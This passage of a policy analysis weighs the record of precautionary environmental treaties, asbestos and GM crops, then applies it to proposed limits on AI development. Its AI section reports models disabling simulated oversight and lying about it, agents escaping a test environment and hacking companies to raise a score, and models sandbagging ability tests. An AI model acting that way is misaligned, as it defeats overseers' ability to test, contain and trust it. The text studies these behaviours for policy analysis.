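The solution is about 22%. The same reasoning from the other side, with four or fewer successes, gives an upper end of about 96%.

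| What counts | Cases | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, strict reading | 3 of 6 | 50% | 12–88% |
| Success, lenient reading | 4 of 6 | 67% | 22–96% |
| Any real hazard, however small | 6 of 6 | 100% | 54–100% |
| A false positive as a whole | 0 of 6 | 0% | 0–46% |

Even these wide intervals are too narrow, because they cover only the chance error in a random sample of six independent treaties. Many of the same governments made all six decisions between 1982 and 1998, and the best-known treaties are not a random sample. That selection problem also weakens the surveys of alleged false alarms. Counting the four bans that nobody can judge yet would put the lenient share anywhere between 40% and 80%, depending on how they turn out.

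The count also depends on how cases are defined. None of the six regimes was a false positive as a whole, but Europe's refusal of GM imports and Kenya's ban both were. Adding Kenya as a seventh case would lower the lenient share to four in seven.

### What makes a mistake expensive

The size of a treaty's scientific error is a poor guide to its cost. The ban on dumping packaged radioactive waste was the most out of proportion to the hazard, but it cost little. The GM restrictions were based on a moderate hazard to wildlife and probably cost far more, at least in poor countries.

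Much of the difference comes from what substitutes were available. Countries that stopped dumping waste already had sites on land. European farmers without insect-resistant maize had conventional seed and chemicals that worked fairly well. Eggplant growers in Bangladesh had no comparable alternative, which is why the Bt variety raised their yields by half. Substitutes can also create new risks, as HFCs did by contributing to warming. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein 2002) gives the example of a strict American limit on arsenic in tap water, which might make water so expensive that people would switch to private wells with more arsenic.

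Who bears the loss also matters. Sunstein cites research suggesting that a regulation that takes money from the poorest fifth of a population causes twice as many deaths as one that takes it from the richest fifth. He thinks a ban on the insecticide DDT is probably justified in rich countries but harmful in some poor ones, where DDT may be the cheapest and most effective option. A rule that does little harm in the rich countries that adopt it can therefore do much more harm in poor countries that copy it.

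Forgone benefits are easy to overlook. People dislike losing what they have more than they like gaining something of equal value, and Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that this leads them to count the dangers of a new activity and ignore its possible benefits. Driftnet crews could point to idle boats and calculate their losses in dollars, but nobody could identify a child who would have kept her sight if Golden Rice had reached her village. A restriction on a new product may therefore meet very little of the organised resistance that helps to expose a mistake when an existing industry is restricted.

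These patterns come from a handful of cases, so it is reasonable to expect them elsewhere, but they are not well established. They suggest that the most harmful mistakes will involve new products that have no good substitute and whose main users would have been poor.

### How long mistakes last

One defence of early action is that a mistaken restriction does limited damage, because governments can lift it if later evidence shows it is unnecessary. According to *A precautionary public health protection strategy*, which deals with power lines and childhood leukaemia, applying the precautionary principle implies a commitment to review the measure and fund research. Governments have kept that commitment unevenly.

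| Measure | Evidence that it went too far | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swine flu vaccination, United States | No epidemic by December 1976 | Government suspended it that month | None |
| Halt to new approvals of irradiated food, United States | World Health Organization review, 1981 | Regulators approved new uses during the 1980s | A few years |
| GM import ban, Kenya | Retraction of the rat study, 2013 | Cabinet lifted it in 2022 | Almost 9 years |
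| Zero catch limits for plentiful whales | Tested catch procedure, 1994 | Limits remain at zero | 32 years so far |
| Ban on dumping packaged radioactive waste | Monitoring results, 1995 | Governments confirmed it in 2016 | 31 years so far |

The delays for whaling and radioactive waste are partly deliberate, since many governments oppose both practices for reasons other than evidence of harm. Kenya is a clearer example of slow correction, though a drought seems to have contributed more to the correction than the retraction did.

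Vaccination stopped quickly because it required doctors to keep giving injections and officials to keep paying for them. A ban needs no further action to continue, and the whaling and dumping bans stay in force until a large majority votes to end them. If a restriction lapsed unless governments renewed it, its supporters would be the ones who had to act.

Governments have been quicker to strengthen restrictions that were too weak. They tightened the ozone limits after three years and replaced the flat 30% sulphur cut after nine. In both cases scientists, campaigners and some governments were already pressing for more. The claim that mistakes are soon corrected holds better for restrictions that are too weak than for those that are too strict.

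### A rule for acting early

Arguments about precaution often turn on whether anyone has proved the hazard. According to *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, that is the wrong question for a regulator, who has to decide whether to act as though a risk estimate were true. Such a decision depends on the consequences as well as the evidence. Four quantities are enough for a simple version:

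- p is the probability that the hazard is real.
- L is the loss if it is real and nobody ever acts.
- r is the share of that loss that acting now rather than later averts.
- C is the cost of acting before the truth is known.

Early action pays when

p × r × L > C

People often forget r, but it matters because most of the benefit can come from acting at all rather than from acting early, as the ozone case showed. Rearranging the rule shows that early action is worthwhile when the probability is at least C ÷ (r × L).

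The table applies the rule to two sets of numbers, one similar to the ozone case and one similar to a poor country's decision about a GM crop.

| | Ozone-like | GM-like |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the hazard is real (p) | 50% | 5% |
| Loss if nobody acts (L) | $2,500 billion | $20 billion |
| Share averted by acting now (r) | 5% | 10% |
| Expected loss averted (p × r × L) | $62.5 billion | $0.1 billion |
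| Cost of acting now (C) | $24 billion | $0.67 billion |
| Lowest probability at which acting now pays | 19% | 33% |

The ozone-like loss is the Canadian study's $459 billion in damage to fisheries, farming and materials, plus its 333,500 skin cancer deaths, valued at $6 million each. The cost assumes that governments would have spent about a tenth of that study's $235 billion before learning whether CFCs were to blame. The GM-like cost is five years of delay at the lowest estimate for insect-resistant cowpea in Nigeria, $33 million and 100 lives a year, with each life valued at $1 million. The other figures are guesses chosen to be plausible.

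Acting early is worth the cost in the ozone-like case, even though it averts only a twentieth of the loss, because the loss is so large. In the GM-like case, the benefits fall far short of the cost. With the same probability and the same r, the hazard would have to threaten losses of more than $130 billion to justify the delay. Comparing only a ban with no action would miss cheaper measures. For example, if rules on testing or spraying cost $50 million instead of $670 million, they would be worth having at a probability of 2.5%.

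### Waiting to learn

The rule is slightly too hard on early action when the cost is a one-off expense, such as new equipment. As in the solvent example, governments that wait still have to pay if the hazard is real, so acting early wastes the money only if it is not. With S as the cost of a study that would settle the matter, acting now is better than waiting when

p × r × L + S > (1 − p) × C

The right-hand side is the value of waiting, which is the expense a government can expect to avoid by learning the truth before it acts. In the ozone-like case, waiting saves $12 billion on average and costs $62.5 billion plus the price of the study. Waiting would be the better choice only if the delay caused less than about 1% of the eventual loss.

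In this version, waiting would have been wiser if the 1987 treaty had bound governments to spend the whole $235 billion whatever they found out later. Acting at once would then have risked wasting $118 billion on average to save $62.5 billion. Governments therefore need less evidence to justify a restriction that they can easily withdraw.

Waiting is useful only if it changes what people know. The paper on power lines compares early studies of a suspected hazard to medical screening tests, which produce many false alarms and need confirmation. Suppose a suspected hazard has a 5% chance of being real, and a study finds harm for 90% of suspected hazards that are real and 10% of those that are not. One study that finds harm raises the probability to 32%, just below the GM-like threshold, and a second, independent one raises it to 81%. Kenya imposed its ban after a single weak study.

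Waiting for evidence also requires someone to fund the studies. The European Environment Agency reports that over two decades only about 3% of the EU's €28.5 billion in public research funding for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology went to studying their possible hazards. At that level of funding, governments that promise to wait for evidence may not get much of it.

Irreversible harm raises r because later action cannot repair it. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, calls the appropriate response "act, then learn" and compares early precautions to a financial option. A government pays a limited sum now to be able to prevent a larger loss later, and if the danger turns out to be slight, it loses only that sum.

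But Sunstein points out that in one sense every loss is irreversible, because lost time can't be recovered. If a country extracts oil five years late, it can't get those years back, and the same is true of a harvest. A child's death while regulators deliberate is also irreversible, so there can be irreversible losses on both sides of the decision. He distinguishes this from a second sense of irreversibility, the loss of something irreplaceable, such as a species. That sense applies better to the right whale dolphin than to CFCs, and it does not fit the rule at all, because the rule requires a single figure for L.

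The prospect of learning more does not always favour more caution now. A government that expects to find a cheap remedy soon can reasonably tolerate more risk in the meantime. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) reviews the economic models and concludes that the prospect of learning favours caution for every possible kind of new information only under a restricted class of preferences.

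The rule's deeper weakness is that it covers only harms someone has thought of. In 1987, nobody's calculation of L included the reactions on polar clouds. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) addresses this by adding a leftover category for outcomes nobody has described. One of its criteria favours the safe option if the category's weight, multiplied by the smallest advantage the safe option would have there, exceeds the risky option's weighted advantage in the outcomes people can describe. If the category has a weight of 0.1 and the risky option's weighted advantage is 2 units, the safe option has to be more than 20 units better in every outcome nobody has described. The criterion is logically tidy, but somebody still has to set a minimum for the benefit of avoiding an outcome that nobody can describe.

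Taleb (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, instead reserves the principle for harm that could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. Averages are misleading for such risks because there is no recovering from ruin. A society that accepts a 1% chance of ruin every year has about a 37% chance of lasting a century. None of the six regimes clearly dealt with a danger of that kind, since even ozone depletion would have left governments decades to act.

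### Precaution as a source of risk

Sunstein objects mainly to the strong form of precaution, which calls for regulation whenever there is a plausible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. He does not object to weaker versions such as Rio's Principle 15. He argues that the strong form gives no guidance because restricting an activity also carries risks. Taken literally, it forbids both nuclear power and the coal plants that would replace it.

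Expensive rules may also cause deaths by making people poorer, since poorer people tend to die younger. Sunstein cites estimates of one death for every $7 million to $50 million of regulatory cost, while accepting that both the effect and its size are disputed. The stricter arsenic limit would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between 6 lives and more than 100. At those rates, the expense could cause 4 to 29 deaths. The limit's net effect could therefore range from close to 100 lives saved a year to more than 20 lost.

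The same calculation gives opposite results for two of the treaties. American sulphur controls cost about $3 billion a year, which implies 60 to 430 deaths. Their estimated health benefits, about $110 billion, are equivalent to avoiding some 18,000 deaths valued at $6 million each. For packaged radioactive waste, the illustrative cost of $23 million a year implies between half a death and three deaths. Dumping would have caused about half a death a year even if 500 million Europeans had all received the dose calculated for the Atlantic drums. Sunstein's objection is therefore weak against the sulphur controls and fairly strong against the dumping ban, if the ban is judged only as protection from radiation.

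Sachs, who defends the strong principle, replies that it shifts the burden of proof, so that the people who create a risk have to study and justify it. He says it does not ignore such trade-offs or aim to remove all risk. The driftnet case gives him some support, because almost nobody outside the fleets had recorded their catch until governments began to threaten the fishery. But shifting the burden can also create a test that nobody can pass, as it did in the Philippine court's Golden Rice case.

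The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued more broadly that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All", a claim he later defended in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Risk and Safety* (Wildavsky and Wildavsky) compares two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means trying to prevent harm, which works only if people know what the harm will be, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. Resilience means building up wealth, knowledge and organisation, then using them to recover from whatever goes wrong. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky accepts that societies should sometimes prevent large-scale harm but considers resilience usually the better strategy.

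Wildavsky also tested particular warnings in *But Is It True?*. According to the New York Times Book Review, he found that claims of imminent catastrophe were "mostly false, unproven, or negligible", with ozone depletion as the exception. Later evidence supports his conclusions about ozone and most forests, but not about the health effects of sulphur.

Resilience works when harm appears soon and people can repair it, which is true of only some of the six hazards. If an approved GM crop proves harmful, farmers can plant something else the next season. But a dolphin population that has lost most of its members needs decades to recover, however rich the countries around it become.

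### Asbestos and the cost of acting late

Asbestos, a fibrous mineral once common in insulation and brakes, causes harm that people notice late and cannot repair. The European Environment Agency traces warnings to 1898, when the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that its dust was harmful. By 1930 a study had found scarred lungs in 66% of long-term workers at a factory in Rochdale. In 1955 researchers established that asbestos carried a high risk of lung cancer, and in 1959 and 1960 studies linked it to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. France and the EU banned all forms of asbestos in 1998 and 1999.

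These diseases appear 10 to 40 years after exposure, so it was hard to judge the danger from experience. Factories had usually reduced their dust by the time a generation of workers fell ill, so managers could say the danger had passed. Workers in British plants took comfort from the retired colleagues they saw at the annual pensioners' party, although these were only the ones who had survived.

A study for Greenpeace Netherlands, which the agency cites, estimated what an earlier ban would have saved.

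| Netherlands | Expected total, 1969–2030 | Saved by a ban in 1965 instead of 1993 | Share saved (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | 52,600 | 34,000 | 65% |
| Building and compensation costs | 67 billion guilders | 41 billion guilders | 61% |

These figures give a rare real-world estimate of r, much higher than the 5% assumed for ozone. If each victim is valued at €1 million, a common figure in transport studies, the avoidable loss comes to about €53 billion. A Dutch government that put the chance of harm at only 10% could have justified spending €5 billion on an early ban. The ban would probably have cost less, because substitutes for most uses existed by the 1970s and many American oil refineries had used mineral wool in the 1940s and 1950s.

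Asbestos saved some lives. Its promoters claimed that it could have prevented nearly all of the 2,216 deaths in theatre fires in the 1870s and 1880s, and in 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* suggested that it could save more lives than it endangered. But about 400,000 people in Europe are expected to die of cancers caused by asbestos over several decades. Asbestos stayed cheap partly because workers, their families, health services and building owners bore most of the damage.

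The agency concludes that scientists and regulators try too hard to avoid false positives, and that society would gain from accepting a few more to avoid disasters like this one. The example supports that conclusion less directly than it seems to, because scientists widely accepted by 1965 that asbestos caused mesothelioma. The Dutch figures therefore measure the losses from ignoring good evidence, not from waiting for it. A precautionary ban would have come decades earlier, when doctors knew only that asbestos scarred the lungs. Nobody has estimated what that would have saved, but it would also have prevented cancers that no one yet suspected.

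Critics of precaution can cite Golden Rice in reply. If each European asbestos death takes away 15 years of life, the total is about 6 million life-years. The highest estimate of the loss from the delay to Golden Rice in India is 1.4 million life-years, nearly a quarter as many, from one crop in one country. Regulation caused only part of that delay, so the loss it caused is probably much lower, though not trivial. Each side has also chosen its most harmful example. Only 5 of the agency's 34 case studies describe precautionary action.

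According to the available figures, missed hazards have done more harm than mistaken restrictions. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because asbestos deaths are easier to count than the benefits that restrictions prevented.

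## What the record implies for contested AI risk

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists disagreed about how much ozone CFCs would destroy. AI researchers have a more basic disagreement about whether the gravest danger some of them see in AI exists at all. Several groups still want governments to agree on limits, or prepare for them, before that dispute is settled.

### What experts disagree about

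Some harms from AI are well documented. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes criminals using AI systems for scams, blackmail and cyberattacks. Calls for a treaty mostly concern a different danger, "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Some experts think this could end in human extinction. Others think AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

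According to a review by Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require that AI systems have the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the opportunity. In laboratory tests, some models had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. The review nevertheless concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control.

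It covered only evidence published before December 2025, and some of it is already out of date. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). People regained control, so this was not the scenario experts dispute, but it showed that AI agents could evade containment outside a laboratory demonstration.

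Estimates of the probability of the worst outcome vary widely. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with strong records in forecasting contests, put it at 0.12%. Those estimates differ by a factor of about 170, whereas American estimates of eventual ozone loss made before 1987 differed by a factor of about eight.

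Discussion hardly changed either group's view. The groups also looked for questions that events by 2030 would answer, and expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between them by only about one point. They were much closer on the chance of severe harm of various kinds over the next thousand years, which the concerned group put at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Part of their disagreement is therefore about when serious harm might come and what form it would take.

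Forecasts of when AI will reach human level are also uncertain. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Under the survey's demanding definition, AGI must be better than the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, found that every group of forecasters had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable.

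### The evidence dilemma

This uncertainty leaves governments with what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma." Acting too early may entrench useless or harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is hard to escape because AI systems change faster than researchers can study their effects.

The treaty record includes mistakes of both too much caution and too little. Catch limits for plentiful whales are still zero 32 years after scientists found a way to set them safely. Asbestos killed people for decades after doctors warned about it. But in most of those cases, waiting produced better evidence. It may not for AI, because some models can detect when someone is testing them and may behave differently.

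In some experiments, models did worse than usual on ability tests after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. This behaviour would make passing a safety test weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of new models have a dangerous ability, and a test detects 90% of those and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught recognise the test and hide the ability, that chance rises to about 12%.

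None of the six regimes faced a hazard that behaved differently when observed. The closest parallel is the false whaling data that the Soviet Union gave other governments. AI systems may behave differently when tested, so a government that waits for evidence may learn less from testing than it expects.

### Who wants early limits

In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published a case for a coordinated slowdown because it was concerned that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight. It wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced development, as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) presented this as a call to pause, but the company's wording was more conditional.

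On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives had signed, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 names by 2 August. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the statement asks for preparations and does not call for a slowdown now.

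The signatories fear that competition will push companies to automate AI research before anyone can manage the results. Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer a general slowdown to a race, but a company that slows down alone falls behind. Dimitrov explains environmental treaties in a similar way, as agreements in which each party accepts limits in return for limits on the others.

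Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing much faster than political institutions could respond. His September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors.

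The signatories know the technology well, and many would lose money in a slowdown. But they are not a representative sample of AI researchers, and a leading company could gain from rules that hold back its rivals. The number of signatures shows that concern is widespread inside the industry, but it does not measure how likely a catastrophe is.

Other proposals go much further. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement led by the United States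 and China that would limit the computation anyone may use to train an AI model.

| Computation used in training (total operations) | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve and monitor the training |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception |

The draft's upper limit on computing power for training is low. The team estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times that amount to train. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new general-purpose models on that scale. The draft would also ban research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train.

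Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because nobody can reliably predict which model will be the first dangerous one. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which would require much more intrusive inspection. They also doubt that societies could simply adapt, because some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be much cheaper to carry out than to stop.

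They write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10%, and that even this would justify a halt. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI surpasses people at all tasks. The survey measures researchers' opinions, not the danger itself.

Proving the danger would not be enough to justify this treaty. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by two MIRI researchers that inspired the draft. The case for a treaty also requires that a treaty be the best way to avert catastrophe and that governments must adopt it now. The book argues for both claims far less fully than for the danger itself. The case for the European GM moratorium had a similar gap, because rules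 on spraying would have dealt with the real hazard better.

### Who argues against them

The most developed alternative comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They accept that AI may transform the economy, as electricity did, but expect this to take decades because people and organisations change slowly. That would leave time to correct mistakes. They think companies can keep AI systems under control with familiar methods from engineering and computer security, such as monitoring, restricted access and automatic shutdown.

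Narayanan and Kapoor object to treating AI like a weapon whose spread governments must prevent. They argue that limits on who may build it would concentrate power in a few organisations, and that protection would then depend on those organisations never failing. They prefer research that reduces uncertainty and, like Wildavsky, a strategy of resilience. Kapoor helped to write the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Narayanan advised on it, so the disagreement includes people who worked on the scientific assessment.

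July's break-in is awkward for their view because the kind of containment they recommend failed, but it is not decisive, since better computer security might have prevented it. Their argument depends more on whether AI will keep spreading slowly through the economy if AI systems begin to do much of the research.

Other critics reject precaution more generally. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argued in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that rules based on speculative fears delay useful products and weaken the countries that adopt them. Improve the News' *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development* summarises a related objection that a pause could leave people less safe, because they learn to defend against misuse by working with real systems.

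The US government has mostly sided with the critics. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The Associated Press reported that in September 2026 President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, but also signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. The government therefore accepts some oversight but not binding limits on development.

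### The precedents they choose

Both treaty drafts are modeled mainly on arms control. The 2023 draft borrows from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues add many other precedents, including inspections of nuclear plants and the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They note that these precedents show governments can agree on such measures, not that the measures would work for AI.

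The nuclear treaties are also weak evidence about precaution, because nobody doubted by 1968 that nuclear weapons could destroy cities. They are evidence about whether rivals can inspect each other, but not about how often contested warnings prove right. A closer precedent in the MIRI paper is the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, where biologists agreed to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA, the technique later used to make GM crops.

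Charlie Harrison's *Go Mobilize?* (2023) draws lessons from the European protests against GM crops on how campaigners might win a pause in AI. The protests helped stop approvals for years, but the resulting moratorium was overbroad, so a campaign's success is weak evidence that its demands were right.

Critics of the precautionary principle prefer to cite nuclear power. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen calls the principle an enemy of progress and claims that its inventors wanted to stop civilian nuclear power, but legal historians trace it to a West German law on air pollution. His broader point is stronger, because restrictions on nuclear plants may well have prolonged the use of coal, which kills many people through air pollution. But critics choose nuclear power because it supports their argument, just as supporters of precaution choose asbestos.

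### Treaties as a filtered sample

By the lenient standard, four of the six regimes in this report succeeded. Each of the six warnings had to persuade enough scientists and governments before it led to a restriction, and most warnings never get that far. The two-thirds success rate therefore can't be used as the probability that a contested warning about AI is right.

Suppose that 60 of 200 contested warnings were right, and that governments adopted treaties on 40% of the right warnings and 5% of the wrong ones.

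| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All warnings | 60 | 140 | 30% |
| Warnings that led to a treaty | 24 | 7 | 77% |
| Warnings that did not | 36 | 133 | 21% |

A researcher who studied only the treaties would find that 77% of the warnings were right, compared with 30% of all warnings. The chance that the warning about loss of control of AI is right should be judged against a rate somewhere between the rate for all warnings and the rate for those that never led to a treaty. Scientists have already scrutinized it a good deal without reaching agreement, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

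How misleading the treaty record is depends on why the other warnings did not lead to treaties. If scientific scrutiny ruled them out, the warnings that led to treaties were more likely to be right than warnings in general. If governments rejected them only because action was expensive, the rejected warnings were just as likely to be right as the accepted ones. Had governments in the example acted on 15% of all warnings regardless of merit, 30% of the treaties would have addressed a real hazard, the same share as among all warnings.

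Real governments probably respond to both evidence and cost. The lack of an AI treaty is therefore only weak evidence that the danger is small, especially because the industry is so valuable. In the example, governments ignored 36 correct warnings, as real governments ignored the warning about leaded petrol.

Mazur's study of health warnings, 58% of which proved valid, avoids part of this problem because it included warnings that governments had not acted on. But those warnings mostly concerned products already in use, so scientists could look for victims. Scientists cannot yet do the same for the worst fears about AI, because those concern systems that nobody has built.

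### How much weight the record deserves

One way to use the record is to average its success rate with an estimate based on other evidence about AI. Giving the record half the weight counts the two equally, while giving it full weight replaces everything else a person believes about AI. The table shows the averages for the sceptics and the concerned group, first with the two-thirds success rate and then with the 30% rate from the invented example, which corrects for filtering.

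| Starting estimate and success rate used | No weight | Half weight | Full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics (0.12%), record at 67% | 0.12% | 33% | 67% |
| Concerned group (20%), record at 67% | 20% | 43% | 67% |
| Sceptics (0.12%), record at 30% | 0.12% | 15% | 30% |
| Concerned group (20%), record at 30% | 20% | 25% | 30% |

Giving the uncorrected record half weight makes the sceptics' estimate almost 280 times as high and nearly eliminates a disagreement that long discussion did not shift. Six old treaties should not change beliefs about a new technology that much.

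The method of averaging also matters. At half weight, averaging the percentages would raise the sceptics' estimate to 33%, while taking the geometric mean of the odds would raise it to about 5%. The facts about the treaties don't determine which method is right.

A more serious problem is that the treaty record and the forecasts cover different events. The record counts a hazard as large if it seriously depleted one species of dolphin. The forecasters were estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe, which none of the six regimes dealt with. The record may reasonably raise someone's estimate of the chance that advanced AI will do serious harm of some kind, but it gives almost no information about extinction and should barely affect estimates of that risk.

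Giving even a little weight to a contested risk could reverse a decision. Suppose a ten-year halt would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, and that without the halt AI would prevent 2% of the world's roughly 60 million annual deaths. The halt would then lead to 12 million deaths that AI would have prevented. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved by the halt would be higher than that if the chance of extinction were above 1.5%.

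The concerned group's estimate of 20% is far above that threshold, and the sceptics' 0.12% is far below it. But if the sceptics gave the uncorrected treaty record a weight of just over 2%, their estimate would cross the threshold and they would have to support the halt. An argument that depends on giving such a small weight to such a poor comparison is not a good reason to change one's mind. The decision depends much more on direct evidence about AI and on the benefits and drawbacks of a halt.

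### How AI differs from the treaty cases

AI also differs from the activities in the treaty record in ways that affect whether early limits are worthwhile.

| Difference | Effect on the case for early limits |
|---|---|
| No ready substitute for more capable general-purpose AI | Weakens it |
| Potentially large benefits forgone | Weakens it |
| Rapid technical change | Strengthens the case for acting soon, but makes rules obsolete faster |
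| Difficult verification | Weakens it now, but waiting may make verification harder still |
| Learning depends partly on use | Weakens the case for a full halt |
| Possibly irreversible loss | Strengthens it |

**Substitutes and benefits.** Refrigerator makers could replace CFCs, and squid boats could switch from driftnets to hooks, but a more capable general-purpose AI has no obvious substitute. The MIRI draft reduces the loss from forgoing one by allowing people to keep existing models and by encouraging specialised systems for medicine, science and industry. The remaining loss depends on whether those systems could deliver most of the benefits. As with GM crops, the people who lose most may be those with the fewest alternatives, such as patients in places with few doctors.

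Delay does more harm when a technology changes quickly, but rules also go out of date sooner. According to a study cited by Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer would no longer need approval under the draft. The draft therefore restricts research as well as computation. The Montreal Protocol did not face this problem, because the amount of CFC needed to destroy a tonne of ozone does not fall each year.

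**Verification.** Advanced AI needs thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make, which helps inspectors. But the MIRI draft would let people keep unmonitored computing power equal to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their maximum speed, these chips would take about four years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations for training a new model, but only about five months to reach its limit of 10²³ operations for further training of an existing model. Small groups could therefore break the lower limit without owning enough chips to attract inspection.

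Research is harder still to police. Scientists can detect banned chemicals by measuring the air, as they have with HFC-23, but they can't detect a better training method that way. The draft therefore relies on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. It estimates that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. Tracking them could work, but it would intrude on people's working lives far more than any of the six regimes did.

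To enforce its rules, the draft treaty allows cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes against facilities that break them, even in countries that have not joined. The United States threatened trade sanctions over driftnets, but nobody proposed military strikes on the boats. A strike on a nuclear-armed country's data centres could start a war, and a full assessment of the treaty would have to include that risk. Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks, including losses to industry and some risk that governments would abuse their new powers, but they think an uncontrolled race carries more risk of authoritarian rule.

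Europe could postpone GM crops and still learn about their effects from American farms. A worldwide halt to advanced AI would leave no such comparison, and people would have less experience defending themselves against the technology. But a trial large enough to reveal the most serious dangers might itself cause them, as with ocean fertilisation. Controlled tests and gradual release partly avoid this problem, provided that models behave the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

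Extinction is the clearest case of an irreversible loss, but smaller steps can be irreversible too. Some companies publish their models' "weights", the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall them afterwards. Irreversibility supports early limits on releasing dangerous models more clearly than it supports a halt to all advanced training, because a halt that delayed medical treatments would also cause irreversible losses.

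The possibility of extinction can outweigh all the other differences if its probability is more than tiny and a treaty would reduce it substantially. If either condition is not met, an AI treaty has most of the features that made restrictions costly in the earlier cases.

### Provisions for correcting a mistake

Governments have been slow to lift restrictions that went too far, so the terms for changing an AI treaty matter almost as much as its limits. The MIRI draft includes some of the provisions found in earlier agreements.

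| Provision | MIRI draft | An earlier agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | None | Central Arctic fishing halt: 16 years, then renewable |
| Scheduled review | Every 3 years | Radioactive waste ban: every 25 years |
| Research | Bans research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, but allows approved safety evaluations | Ocean fertilisation rules: allow approved research |
| Changing the agreement | Every member of a council led by the United States and China must agree | Whaling catch limits: three-quarters of votes |
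| Leaving | 12 months' notice, and the country must give up its large chip clusters | Whaling: Iceland and Japan left and resumed hunting |

The frequent reviews are an improvement, but a review changes nothing unless the council agrees, so either the United States or China could keep a mistaken ban in place. The paper suggests conditions for ending the restrictions, such as years of success in AI safety research and wide agreement that its methods work. But it leaves the details open, and a government could always demand more evidence, as the Philippine court did when it required full certainty about Golden Rice.

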